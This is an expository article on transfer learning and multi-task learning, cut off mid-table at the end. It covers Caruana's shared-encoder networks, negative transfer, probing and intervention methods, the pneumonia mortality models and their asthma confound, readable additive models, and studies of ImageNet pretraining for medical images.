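# Transfer learning and multi-task learning: reusing learned representations without making them explicit

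## How neural networks reuse what they have learned

In transfer learning, a model trained on one task (the source task) provides the starting point for learning another (the target task). In multi-task learning, one model trains on several tasks at the same time, and the tasks share part of the model. Both methods can save data and computing time, and both can produce a more accurate model than training on each task separately.

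An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. For any one input, the outputs of the units in a middle layer (their activations) form a list of numbers, or vector, which is the network's representation of the input. A property of the input that the vector encodes, such as the position of an edge in a picture, is called a feature. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors and only sometimes to a single unit. Features arise in training because they lower the error, without anyone choosing them, and transfer learning and multi-task learning reuse them.

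### One encoder, two heads

A neural network can be divided into an encoder and a head. The encoder f turns an input x into a representation, h = f(x), and the head turns h into an answer for one task. With two tasks, two heads share the same encoder, y1 = g1(h) and y2 = g2(h).

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) describes a small network of this kind. The input is a line of 32 pixels from a simulated picture of a road, and the encoder is one layer of 16 units. One head predicts the steering direction, another predicts whether the road has one lane or two, and seven more estimate features such as the position of the road's left edge. If every unit also has one adjustable offset, the encoder has 32 × 16 + 16 = 528 adjustable numbers and each head has 17.

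Suppose that only the steering head and the left-edge head are in play, with errors L1 and L2. Training lowers the sum L1 + L2. The weights of g1 respond to L1 alone and those of g2 to L2 alone, but the encoder's weights respond to both:

change in f ∝ −(∂L1/∂f + ∂L2/∂f)

Caruana traced the benefits of multi-task learning to this sum. The position of the road's edge may be hard to learn from steering examples but easy to learn from examples labelled with that position. Once the encoder has learned the feature for one head, the other can use it too, which Caruana called eavesdropping. Given the same road images, the full network with nine heads had a steering error of 0.058, against 0.069 for the best of the networks trained on steering alone.

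### Which weights change

When f and g1 already exist, an engineer can add a second task by frozen transfer, which means copying the encoder f, holding its 528 numbers fixed and training only the 17 numbers in a new head, g2. This takes little compute and doesn't affect the first task, but g2 can use only the information that f already encodes.

Fine-tuning starts from the same copy and trains the encoder and the new head together. This changes the encoder from f to some f′ that suits the target task better. The old head g1 was fitted to f and may work badly with f′. Language models answer every task in text, so they need no separate heads, and fine-tuning one means training the same weights further on new data.

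In joint multi-task training, all the weights, those of f, g1 and g2, start at random values and change together. Caruana preferred this to training in sequence, because a sequence requires choosing an order, and the task learned second can't help the task learned first. Joint training needs the data for every task at once. The tasks also have to learn at similar rates, because if one head starts to memorise its examples while another is still improving, the shared layer can cause the slower task to start memorising too.

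### Early work, and transfer that hurts

Histories of the subject often begin in the 1990s, but Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published a paper on transfer in a neural network in 1976. It appeared in Croatian, in the proceedings of a symposium at Bled in Slovenia, and stayed unknown until Bozinovski (2020) drew attention to it in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*. In *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks*, Pratt, Mostow and Kamm (1991) took weights from small networks trained on parts of a speech-recognition problem and put them into a larger network, which then learned up to ten times faster than from random weights. Caruana (1993) argued in *Multitask Learning* that collecting extra training signals might be more practical than writing down what human experts know. His 1997 paper of the same title defined multi-task learning,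 in terms still used today, as improving performance on unseen examples by training related tasks in parallel on a shared representation. The extra tasks act as an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others.

Reuse can also cause negative transfer, where training on a source task makes a network perform worse on the target task than it would have otherwise. Bozinovski's experiments of 1976–78 showed this with letters drawn on a grid of 7 by 5 points. A blank network needed two teaching trials to learn A and B, but a network that had already learned E and F needed eight. Earlier learning helped with other letters. A blank network needed twelve trials to learn E, F and T, while one that had already learned A, B and T needed only three.

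*Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* (Pratt, 1992) proposes a reason why earlier learning can interfere with new learning. Each unit in the first layer draws a dividing line through the space of inputs. After training, the weights that define this line are often large, which pushes the unit's output y close to 0 or 1. The rule that updates the weights contains the factor y(1 − y), which is then close to zero, so a line that served the source task barely moves even where it separates nothing in the target data. In a toy problem, a network with copied weights needed about 3,100 passes through the data, compared with 600 for one with random starting weights. Over seven more realistic tasks, plain copying led to significantly worse final scores than random starting weights.

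Pratt's remedy was to score each copied line by how well it separated the classes of the target task, and to shrink the weights of the lines that scored badly. The toy problem then took 390 passes. On the seven tasks, the rescaled networks reached the same final accuracy as the randomly initialized ones and learned faster on six. The method didn't require knowing what any unit stood for, because the score depended only on where the lines fell among the target examples.

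Joint training may also make some tasks worse. When Caruana trained one network to predict a robot's sensor readings at four distances, the error at eight metres fell by 11 percent while the error at one metre rose by 3 percent, a rise too small to be statistically significant. Caruana guessed that hard tasks may gain at the expense of easy ones, but had no theory of which tasks would help each other, and advised trying joint training on each problem.

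### Explicit and implicit representations

In 1991, the year of Pratt's speech experiments, Towell and Shavlik took nearly the opposite position in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. They argued that it is difficult to transfer what a trained network has learned to related problems because no one can tell why it makes its decisions, and that one should therefore convert the network into rules.

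The worked example is a unit Z with seven inputs, A to G. After the weights are simplified, inputs A, C and F have weights of 6.1 and the other four have weights of 1.1. The unit switches on when the total exceeds 10.9. Any two of the heavy inputs give 12.2, which is enough, but one heavy input with all four light ones gives only 10.5. The light inputs therefore never affect the result, and the unit is equivalent to the rule "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z".

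That rule is an explicit representation, one whose parts have stated meanings that a person can check, edit and use outside the network. A biologist can compare it with what is known about the gene, change the 2 to a 3, or apply it with pencil and paper. A formula is also an explicit representation. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, where the variable m stands for mass, and raising m raises the predicted pull.

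The sixteen numbers in Caruana's road network need not correspond to sixteen nameable things, because training does not reserve a unit for each feature. Somebody who understands none of them can still copy the encoder into a new program and benefit from it. Pratt and colleagues were therefore right on the narrow point that reuse does not require translation. They also suspected that what a network learns may not be easy to express in symbols. The other half of Towell and Shavlik's complaint still stands, because people who copy weights without reading them cannot check what else they are copying.

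On two DNA analysis problems, the researchers' explicit rules classified unseen examples at least as well as the networks they came from. But the method worked only on networks that the researchers had built from rules, so that the units had labels from the start. It did not extend to networks with an arbitrary starting configuration, which almost everyone else was training. Caruana wrote that his 1997 paper was about accuracy, not the intelligibility of what the network learned.

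### Three claims and their tests

A report of successful transfer can claim that reuse raised the score, that researchers know what the network reused, and that the result holds for tasks or inputs unlike those used in training. Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

Whether reuse helps is tested by comparing it with training from scratch on the same target data. A badly tuned baseline makes any method look good, so Caruana trained single-task networks of several sizes and compared the shared network with the best of them. Caruana also shuffled the labels of the extra tasks among the examples, which kept the additional outputs but destroyed their connection with the main task. The advantage disappeared, so it had come from the information in the labels and not from having more outputs. Speed and final accuracy also need to be compared separately, since Pratt's rescaled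 networks learned faster than networks trained from scratch but only matched their final accuracy.

Finding out what a network reused is harder. Caruana trained a single network on 120 artificial functions and measured how strongly each output depended on each of its 64 hidden units. Outputs for similar functions depended on the same units. This method shows how much the outputs share, but not what the shared units encode.

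To test what information a representation contains, researchers usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the representation. To test for tense, for example, a researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled sentences through it, and trains the probe to predict each sentence's tense from its representation alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, the representation contains information about tense, but this does not show that the network uses that information to do its task.

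Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One group was trained only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. Another was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. They then probed both groups for tense. For one typical encoder, the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time in the past-tense group and 82.9 percent in the mixed group, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

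Much of the information about tense had come from the word embeddings the networks started with, which are vectors for words learned in an earlier round of training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, in networks trained on the full range of sentences, the probe's accuracy for the same type of encoder fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. That was still above chance, and in a further set of artificial tasks the networks encoded properties that the experimenters had scattered through the data as noise. These were small networks of an older design, but the gap in the reasoning does not depend on the design, because a probe measures what is present in h, and the head may ignore it.

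Under Freiesleben's definition, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering it changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions. A probe gives evidence only about the activity, so to test the role, a researcher must intervene by changing the representation and observing the output.

One kind of intervention deletes the property, and *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) mentions a method that does this by repeated projection. If a probe reads tense along a direction w of length one, then h′ = h − (w·h)w is the vector h without its component along w. The researcher trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and continues until no probe of that type succeeds. If the head then performs as well as before, it was not relying on tense in that form.

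Another kind of intervention adds a vector to the representation. The researcher averages h over inputs that produce one behaviour, subtracts the average over inputs that produce the opposite, and adds a multiple of the difference v to new representations, h + αv. Language models will refuse or accept requests depending on how much of such a vector the researcher adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count this as evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but conclude nothing further from it. The added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally take, and a direction found with one model or set of inputs may fail with another. A successful intervention therefore supports stronger claims than a successful probe, but still falls well short of an explicit account of the mechanism.

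A researcher can test the claim about new tasks and inputs in two ways. One is to hold a whole task out of training and try the model on it afterwards. The other is to keep the task but use out-of-distribution inputs, which are drawn from a different range or population than the training examples. A model that succeeds only after fine-tuning has passed neither test, because fine-tuning adapts the encoder to the new data. Some of Pratt's experiments used pairs of populations, such as vowels spoken by women and then by men, or heart patients in Hungary and then in Switzerland. Without further training, the source networks did far worse on the target data than networks trained on that data from random weights.

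## Predicting pneumonia deaths with a multi-task network

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared machine-learning methods for judging which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. About 3 million people in the United States caught pneumonia each year. Hospitals admitted 900,000 of them, of whom 100,000 died, but many patients could have recovered at home in more comfort and at less cost. The most accurate model was a multi-task neural network, but the researchers chose not to use it on patients.

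The main set of records covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, of whom 1,542 (10.9 percent) died. For most patients, it included 30 measurements that a doctor can take before admission, such as age, sex and pulse, and 35 lab results, such as blood counts and blood gases, that usually arrive only afterwards. The lab results are quite informative about how ill a patient is, but a model meant to help decide whether to admit a patient can't use them as inputs because they aren't available yet.

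### Lab results as extra outputs

*Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present* (Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, 1996) used the lab results as outputs instead. Its network feeds the 30 early measurements into a shared encoder, a hidden layer of 64 units. One head ranks the patient's risk of death and the other heads predict the lab results. The lab predictions are needed only during training, to change what the hidden layer learns.

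Few hospitals have 14,000 records to train on, so the researchers deliberately used small samples. In each of ten trials they drew 2,000 patients at random, used 1,000 to adjust the weights and 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested the result on the remaining 12,000 or so. To score a model, they counted the deaths among the 10% of test patients it ranked safest, then did the same for the safest 20%, and so on up to 50%. The error rate is the fraction of the group that died, so 30 deaths among 2,000 patients is an error rate of 0.015.

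The comparison network had the same 30 inputs, 8 hidden units and a single output, trained towards 0 for patients who lived and 1 for patients who died. The multi-task network had additional outputs, and the researchers also changed the target of its risk head. Their method, rankprop, sorts the training patients before each pass through the data. It places everyone who survived below everyone who died, and orders the patients within each group by the network's current predictions. Each patient's rank, rescaled to lie between 0.25 and 0.75, becomes the target for the next pass.

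Ordinary training gives every survivor the target 0, however ill they were, so the network has to give similar answers for very different patients. Ranking lets a sicker survivor have a higher target. Caruana and colleagues conjectured that this gives the network a simpler function to learn, though they did not know under what conditions the repeated sorting converges.

### How much the sharing contributed

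The two changes together cut the error rate in the safest tenth from 0.0140 to 0.0074, and in the safest half from 0.0421 to 0.0364. Caruana later published figures for ranking without the lab outputs, so the effects of the two changes can be separated.

| Patients ranked safest | Ordinary training | Ranking alone | Ranking and lab outputs | Gain from lab outputs significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
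| 10 percent | 0.0140 | 0.0083 | 0.0074 | no |
| 20 percent | 0.0190 | 0.0144 | 0.0127 | no |
| 30 percent | 0.0252 | 0.0210 | 0.0197 | yes |
| 40 percent | 0.0340 | 0.0289 | 0.0269 | yes |
| 50 percent | 0.0421 | 0.0386 | 0.0364 | yes |

Most of the improvement came from ranking, which accounts for about 86 percent of the total in the safest tenth of patients and about 61 percent in the safest half. With ordinary training, the network placed about 257 patients who died in the safest half of the test set, which is roughly 6,100 people. Ranking reduced that number to about 235, and adding the lab outputs reduced it to about 222. In the safest tenth, the lab outputs made a difference of about one death, which is too small to distinguish from chance with ten trials.

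The part of the advantage that does come from multi-task learning seems solid. The single-task network was close to its best size, and the advantage disappeared when Caruana shuffled the lab results among the patients, as it had on the road images. Adding another output that predicted death in the ordinary way, as 0 or 1, lowered the error in the safest tenth from 0.0074 to 0.0066 but may have slightly raised it in the safest half, from 0.0364 to 0.0371.

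Caruana also got a gain of this kind without a hidden layer. In kernel regression, a program predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar patients in its records, and it measures how different two patients are by

distance = √(Σ wᵢ(Δxᵢ)²)

where Δxᵢ is the difference between them on measurement i and wᵢ is the importance of that measurement. When Caruana chose the weights to predict the lab results as well as the deaths, the error in the safest 30 percent fell from 0.0285 to 0.0259. With a few hundred training patients, the single-task version needed about half as much data again to do equally well. What the tasks share in this method is a list of weights on named measurements, and a doctor could read it. So sharing does not by itself make a model unreadable. But the network, whose tasks share 64 unnamed units, had an error of 0.0197 in the same group.

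### How the errors add up at the hidden layer

A hidden unit with activation h connects to output k through a weight vₖ. Training takes four steps for each patient.

1. The program computes every output yₖ, compares it with its target tₖ, and forms an error signal, δₖ = (yₖ − tₖ) × yₖ(1 − yₖ).
2. It multiplies each signal by the connecting weight. The product vₖδₖ measures how much the error of output k would grow if h rose slightly.
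3. It adds the products from all the outputs and multiplies by the slope of the unit itself, which gives δ = h(1 − h) × Σ vₖδₖ.
4. It changes the weight from each input xᵢ to the unit by −ηδxᵢ, where η is a small fixed number called the learning rate.

Suppose h is 0.5 and the product vₖδₖ is 0.01 for the risk head, 0.06 for the head that predicts hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) and 0.02 for the head that predicts potassium. With the risk head alone, δ would be 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. With all three heads it is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, so the unit moves nine times as far in the direction that reduces the risk head's error. If the product for potassium were −0.08, the tasks would conflict, because the sum would be −0.01 and the unit would move the wrong way for predicting risk.

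*Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* (Caruana, 1994) describes five ways this sum can help when two tasks need the same feature F.

The simplest way an extra task can help is through averaging. If the targets of both tasks contain independent noise, the shared layer can learn a feature F that is useful to both, and some of the noise cancels. Survival is a very noisy signal of risk, since many high-risk patients live and a few low-risk patients die. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used a second set of pneumonia records that included each patient's length of stay, which became one of the extra outputs. Patients who stayed a long time were presumably in more danger than those who went home quickly, so length of stay can help a network place patients between the two extremes of risk.

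Even without noise, each of two tasks can provide information that the other lacks. Suppose one task is "A or F" and the other is "not A, or F". When A is true, the answer to the first task is always "true", so a network trained only on that task learns nothing about F from those examples. The answer to the second task, however, is then the value of F. When A is false, the roles are reversed, so a network trained on both tasks learns something about F from every example.

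A third benefit follows from these two. With a clearer signal for F, the network can more easily learn which of its many inputs F depends on. The fourth benefit is eavesdropping, as in the road network.

The fifth concerns which solution the network reaches. Training starts from random weights and can settle in different places, called local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. Caruana built two tasks, the first of which could settle at A or B and the second at A or C. When trained together, both usually settled at A, though the network had room for separate solutions. Caruana then changed the first task so that it strongly favoured B. Nothing in the second task favoured A or C, but it now usually settled at C, because the first task's errors pushed the shared layer away from A.

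Caruana suspected that a representation that suits two tasks is often closer to the real regularity in the data, but admitted in a footnote that there was no direct way to check. The experiments showed that training tends to favor such representations, but showing that they are better would have required interpreting what a network had learned on a real problem.

### When a measurement helps more as an output

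The researchers also trained networks to predict the lab results and fed the predictions into the risk model as additional inputs. On the pneumonia records, this helped less than the extra outputs did. Caruana and de Sa (1997), in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, used some artificial problems to find an explanation.

In one of them, a network receives two numbers, A and B, each written as ten binary digits, and must learn a function of A + B from only 50 examples. For random numbers, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so knowing one is little help in guessing the other. Giving the network a function of A − B as an extra input barely changed the average error, from 0.0648 to 0.0647. Training it to predict that function as an extra output instead lowered the error to 0.0631, a small but statistically significant gain. To predict the difference, the hidden layer has to decode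 A and B from their digits, which it also has to do to predict the sum.

In other problems, Caruana and de Sa supplied A and B directly and added increasing amounts of noise to them. With little noise, A and B were more useful as inputs than as outputs. With a lot of noise, using them as inputs made the network worse than leaving them out, because it relied on them and their noise affected its answer. Using them as outputs never did this harm, since a network that learns to predict a noisy quantity tends to smooth out the noise. A lab result predicted from age and pulse is a very noisy input, but the result in the patient's record is an accurate target.

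### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including an ordinary network with one output, on the 14,199 patients. The methods predicted deaths in hospital. To use these predictions to decide who needs a hospital, the paper explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying when treated in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The data could not test this assumption because every patient in the records had been in hospital. A trial that sent people home at random could have tested it, but would have been unethical.

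One of the methods was a program that learned rules of the form "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death". On one of the project's datasets, the program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but those the researchers asked thought that the pattern was probably real and that treatment explained it. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also watch their breathing more closely and see a doctor sooner.

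A model with this rule may be accurate on every patient in the records and still be dangerous. If doctors used it to decide to send asthmatics home, those patients would lose the treatment that had made them look safe. Testing the model on held-out patients can't expose the problem, because those patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care.

The researchers used logistic regression instead, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could find the weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive. They knew several ways to repair the network too, such as retraining it without the asthma variable. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the network because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women might also have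 received intensive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy is safe.

Nobody had found the asthma pattern in the network itself. The 2015 paper argues that if the rule learner had learned it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", and two years later Caruana wrote that he was "pretty sure" they had. The inference is reasonable because the pattern was in the data and simpler models had learned it, but it doesn't show how strongly the network relied on asthma, or in which patients. Someone could have measured that by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in a set of records and seeing how the predicted risk changed. This check doesn't require understanding the hidden layer, and one could repeat it for each of the few dozen named inputs, though it would miss patterns that appear only in particular combinations of inputs.

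### How much accuracy the project gave up

Caruana and colleagues use AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false alarms, to measure how much the decision reduced predictive performance. AUC equals the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, the multi-task network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, their scores differed by about 0.02.

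The larger gap probably exaggerates the network's advantage. It comes from Cooper and colleagues' 2005 study, which used 1,601 patients for training and 686 for testing. Logistic regression scored about 0.83 with 800 or 1,200 training patients but 0.774 with all 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. The network with ranking and extra outputs scored 0.863, a plain network 0.854, and a set of 35 readable rules 0.851. The differences between these three were not statistically significant.

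The same study estimated that the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home. Five of those 394, or 1.3 percent, died or had another dire outcome, such as a severe complication. Doctors actually sent 280 patients home, and five of them also had dire outcomes. On these figures, the network could have avoided many admissions without more harm. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done just as well at home, which the asthma patients call into question.

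### A model with visible terms

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that adds up separate curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 for death and 0 for survival, so E[y] is the probability p of dying, and g(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) converts p to the log odds. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve over one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface over two, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces.

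The program first fits the curves, then searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs whose combined effect matters. This time there were 46 inputs, including lab tests, which make 1,035 possible pairs. The final model used ten pairs in addition to the 46 curves, so a person can look through all 56 terms. A risk of 10 percent corresponds to a score of about −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35 to the score, which on its own would raise that risk to nearly 14 percent, while being under 50 subtracts 0.27 and lowers it to about 8 percent.

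The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees. Without the ten pairs, its AUC was still 0.854, so most of its advantage over logistic regression came from allowing curves instead of straight lines.

The model had an asthma term, which lowered the predicted risk. A user can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other 55 terms. The edited model will probably score slightly worse on the old records, in which asthmatics did die less often, so someone has to make the change on medical grounds despite the lower score. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the term, as Caruana points out, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should change it.

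Caruana advises against simply removing the asthma variable before training, probably because the model would then learn part of the same pattern from other inputs, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to recognise.

Other terms looked suspicious for the same reason. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and nobody in the 1990s had noticed, because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the records contained no values between 40 and 120. The database had stored every normal or missing heart rate as zero, which affected 91 percent of the patients.

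The model's terms can be inspected, but they do not explain the disease. Caruana and colleagues caution that the curves describe correlations and would change if one added or removed inputs. For example, risk jumps at about age 86, which might mean that doctors treat very old patients differently or might be an accident of the fit.

### Accuracy and readability

Caruana and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and readability was small on these records, although their paper begins from that trade-off and people often cite the case as proof of it. The additive model matched the best of the old networks, according to Caruana, so anyone working with the same data today would have little reason to choose a model they couldn't inspect.

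Some readable models are also easier to read than others. The rule-based models in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules, and few doctors would have read them all. Caruana and colleagues also fitted an additive model to records of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs. It was about as accurate as the best tree-based method, with an AUC of 0.783, but it had more than 4,000 terms. To explain it, they picked three patients and showed the six terms that added most to each one's risk. This can justify a single prediction, but it is a poor way to find an unsuspected rule like the one about asthma.

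Additive models face a more basic obstacle with images and text. They are readable only because their inputs already have meanings, which somebody supplied by recording "asthma" or "age" in a column of its own. A pixel has no such meaning. The same pixel may show part of a lung in one scan and the edge of a rib in the next, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for its brightness. Modelling pairs of pixels would not help much either, because a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, and a shape usually depends on many more than two pixels. Words do have meanings, but a sentence that contains "asthma" may report the disease or rule it out, depending on the words around it.

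A network handles this by building its own features from the raw input, as the encoder in the pneumonia network did on a small scale. One could fit an additive model to those features instead of the pixels. Each curve would be easy to draw, but its horizontal axis would be a hidden unit's activation, and nobody would have specified what that unit measures.

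## Reusing image features, from photographs to medical scans

A common way to build a medical image classifier is to start from a network already trained on photographs. The photographs usually come from ImageNet, whose standard 2012 release has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, including tabby cat, lynx and cheetah. An engineer replaces the head for those classes with one for, say, five grades of eye disease, then fine-tunes the network on scans. It is not obvious why features learned for telling cats apart should help grade eye disease.

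Most of the networks in the early studies were convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how well each spot matches them. After training on photographs, the first layer's filters are almost always blobs of colour or Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. These filters appear with many different photographs and training tasks, so they are probably useful for most tasks. The last layer has one unit for each class of the source task, so the features must change from general to task-specific somewhere between the first layer and the last.

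### Two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, looked for the point where this happens. They split the 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then built new networks for the B classes, copying the first n layers of each from a trained network and starting the rest from random weights, with n from 1 to 7.

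They made four versions for every n. They copied layers from either the network trained on A or the one trained on B, then either froze or fine-tuned them. Copying layers from B to learn B again is an essential control. Those layers were learned on the same task, so if accuracy falls, the cause must be the cut between the copied layers and the new ones.

The original B network classified 62.5 percent of test images correctly. When Yosinski and colleagues froze its first two layers and retrained the rest, the new network did equally well. When they froze the first four or five layers, it did worse, even though the frozen weights came from a network trained on the same task. They attributed this to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers adjust to each other during joint training and retraining only the upper layers can't restore the fit. With six or seven layers frozen, the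 drop in accuracy almost disappeared, because the new network had only one or two layers to relearn.

Frozen layers from the A network had the same problem, and also had features that were too specific to the A classes. Comparing the two sets of frozen networks separates these causes. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. When the network was cut at layer 3, 4 or 5, most of the drop in accuracy came from broken co-adaptation, and when it was cut at layer 6 or 7, most came from overly specific features. A poor result with frozen layers therefore doesn't prove that the features are useless for the target task.

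Fine-tuning avoided these losses and improved accuracy. Networks that began with layers from A and then trained all their weights on B were more accurate than the original B network, by 1.6 percent on average and by 2.1 percent when at least five layers came from A. The extra training time does not explain the gain. These networks trained for 450,000 steps on A and another 450,000 on B, but they were also more accurate, by an average of 1.4 percent, than networks trained for all 900,000 steps on B. Yosinski and colleagues had expected transfer to help with small datasets, but they did not expect an effect to remain after so much retraining on 645,000 images.

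Splitting ImageNet's classes at random is an easy test of transfer because the two halves are similar. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, so each half gets about six or seven, and both networks learn features for cats. When the researchers put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, features transferred less well, though even features from a distant task could do better than random ones.

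### Shuffled images

These experiments showed that training on A leaves something useful behind, and the natural guess is features. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this guess in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* by destroying whatever the features could detect. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to classify photographs, clip art, quick hand drawings and chest X-rays, after cutting each target image into square blocks and shuffling the blocks.

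Neyshabur and colleagues divided images into blocks and shuffled them, then compared a pretrained network with one that started from random weights at every block size. The images were 224 pixels wide, so a block of 224 pixels leaves the picture intact, while blocks of 8 pixels keep some texture. Shuffling single pixels destroys edges and shapes, so a filter for stripes can no longer detect any, but it preserves how much of each colour and brightness the image contains.

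On photographs and clip art, pretraining's relative advantage in accuracy shrank as the shuffled blocks got smaller, as expected if the advantage came from visual features. On hand drawings, it showed no such decline. Pretrained networks also learned shuffled images about as fast as intact ones, while networks that started from random weights slowed down drastically. Part of the benefit of pretraining, especially the speed, therefore can't come from reusing visual features.

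Neyshabur and colleagues credit this part to "low-level statistics" of the data, which describes what survives the shuffling but not how it helps. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019) had proposed part of a mechanism. In a network with random weights, the error signal grows quickly as it passes back through the layers, and a single training step can change the error greatly. Pretrained weights keep the signal at a steady size, so each step has a more predictable effect.

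Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained network separately. The copies made similar mistakes and had similar features. On chest X-rays, the similarity of their features in an early block of layers was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.009 for two networks trained from scratch. In the last block, it was only 0.16. The similarity between a fine-tuned network and its pretrained starting point in that block was 0.05, so fine-tuning had replaced most of what the block encoded.

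The researchers then mixed the weights of two networks,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂,

and measured the accuracy of the mixture as λ went from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. This usually ruins a network, because unit 7 in one may do the job of unit 12 in the other. Two networks trained from scratch did show such a collapse in the middle, even when they had started from the same random weights. Between two fine-tuned copies, accuracy stayed high all the way. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that both copies lie in one basin, a connected region of weights with low error. Liu and colleagues had found something similar across tasks: networks fine-tuned on different datasets all stayed close to the pretrained weights they had in common.

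Two fine-tuned copies of a network ended up closer together in weight space than two networks trained from scratch, but the difference was smaller for chest X-rays than for clip art. On clip art, the fine-tuned copies were 178 units apart and the networks trained from scratch were 822 units apart. On chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255.

### A dispute over medical scans

By 2019, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet was standard practice in medical imaging, but few people had checked whether it helped. A photograph usually has one main object, while a doctor judges a retinal scan by details such as tiny red dots. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared pretrained and random starting weights on about 223,000 chest X-rays and 250,000 retinal images, which can show signs of diabetic eye disease.

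Pretraining changed the scores only slightly. On the retinal images, ResNet-50, a standard network with 23.6 million weights, had an AUC of 96.4 percent when trained from random weights and 96.7 percent after pretraining. A smaller network designed by Raghu and colleagues, with 1.1 million weights, scored 95.8 percent either way. On the X-rays, pretraining changed ResNet-50's AUC from 88.3 to 88.9 percent for fluid in the lungs and from 85.5 to 84.4 percent for consolidation. Both changes were within the spread between repeated runs.

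Pretraining did speed up learning, and Raghu and colleagues tested whether the learned features were the reason. They computed the mean and variance of the weights in each layer of the pretrained network, then drew new random weights with the same mean and variance. This kept each layer's scale but destroyed its features. With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 reached 93.3 percent from ordinary random weights, 94.4 percent from the rescaled random weights and 94.8 percent from the pretrained weights, so scale alone accounted for almost three quarters of the gain.

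The features that did matter were near the input. Copying the first layer sped up training more than adding any other layer did. Raghu and colleagues also tried filling that layer with artificial Gabor filters, which a programmer can write down as a formula with an angle, a width and a spacing between stripes. The network did as well as with the pretrained layer. An explicit representation could therefore replace the learned one in the first layer, but they offered no such formula for the layers above it.

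Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the comparison on five datasets. They also tested vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and learn from data how the squares relate to each other. A convolutional network has some of this built in, because each filter combines neighbouring pixels and is applied in the same way across the image. A transformer such as DeiT-S has almost none of it built in. The table gives scores for models that started from random weights, from random weights matching only the mean and variance of the pretrained ones, and from the pretrained weights.

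| Target images | Number of images | Distance from ImageNet | ResNet-50: random / scale only / pretrained | DeiT-S: random / scale only / pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 3,662 | 160 | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 |
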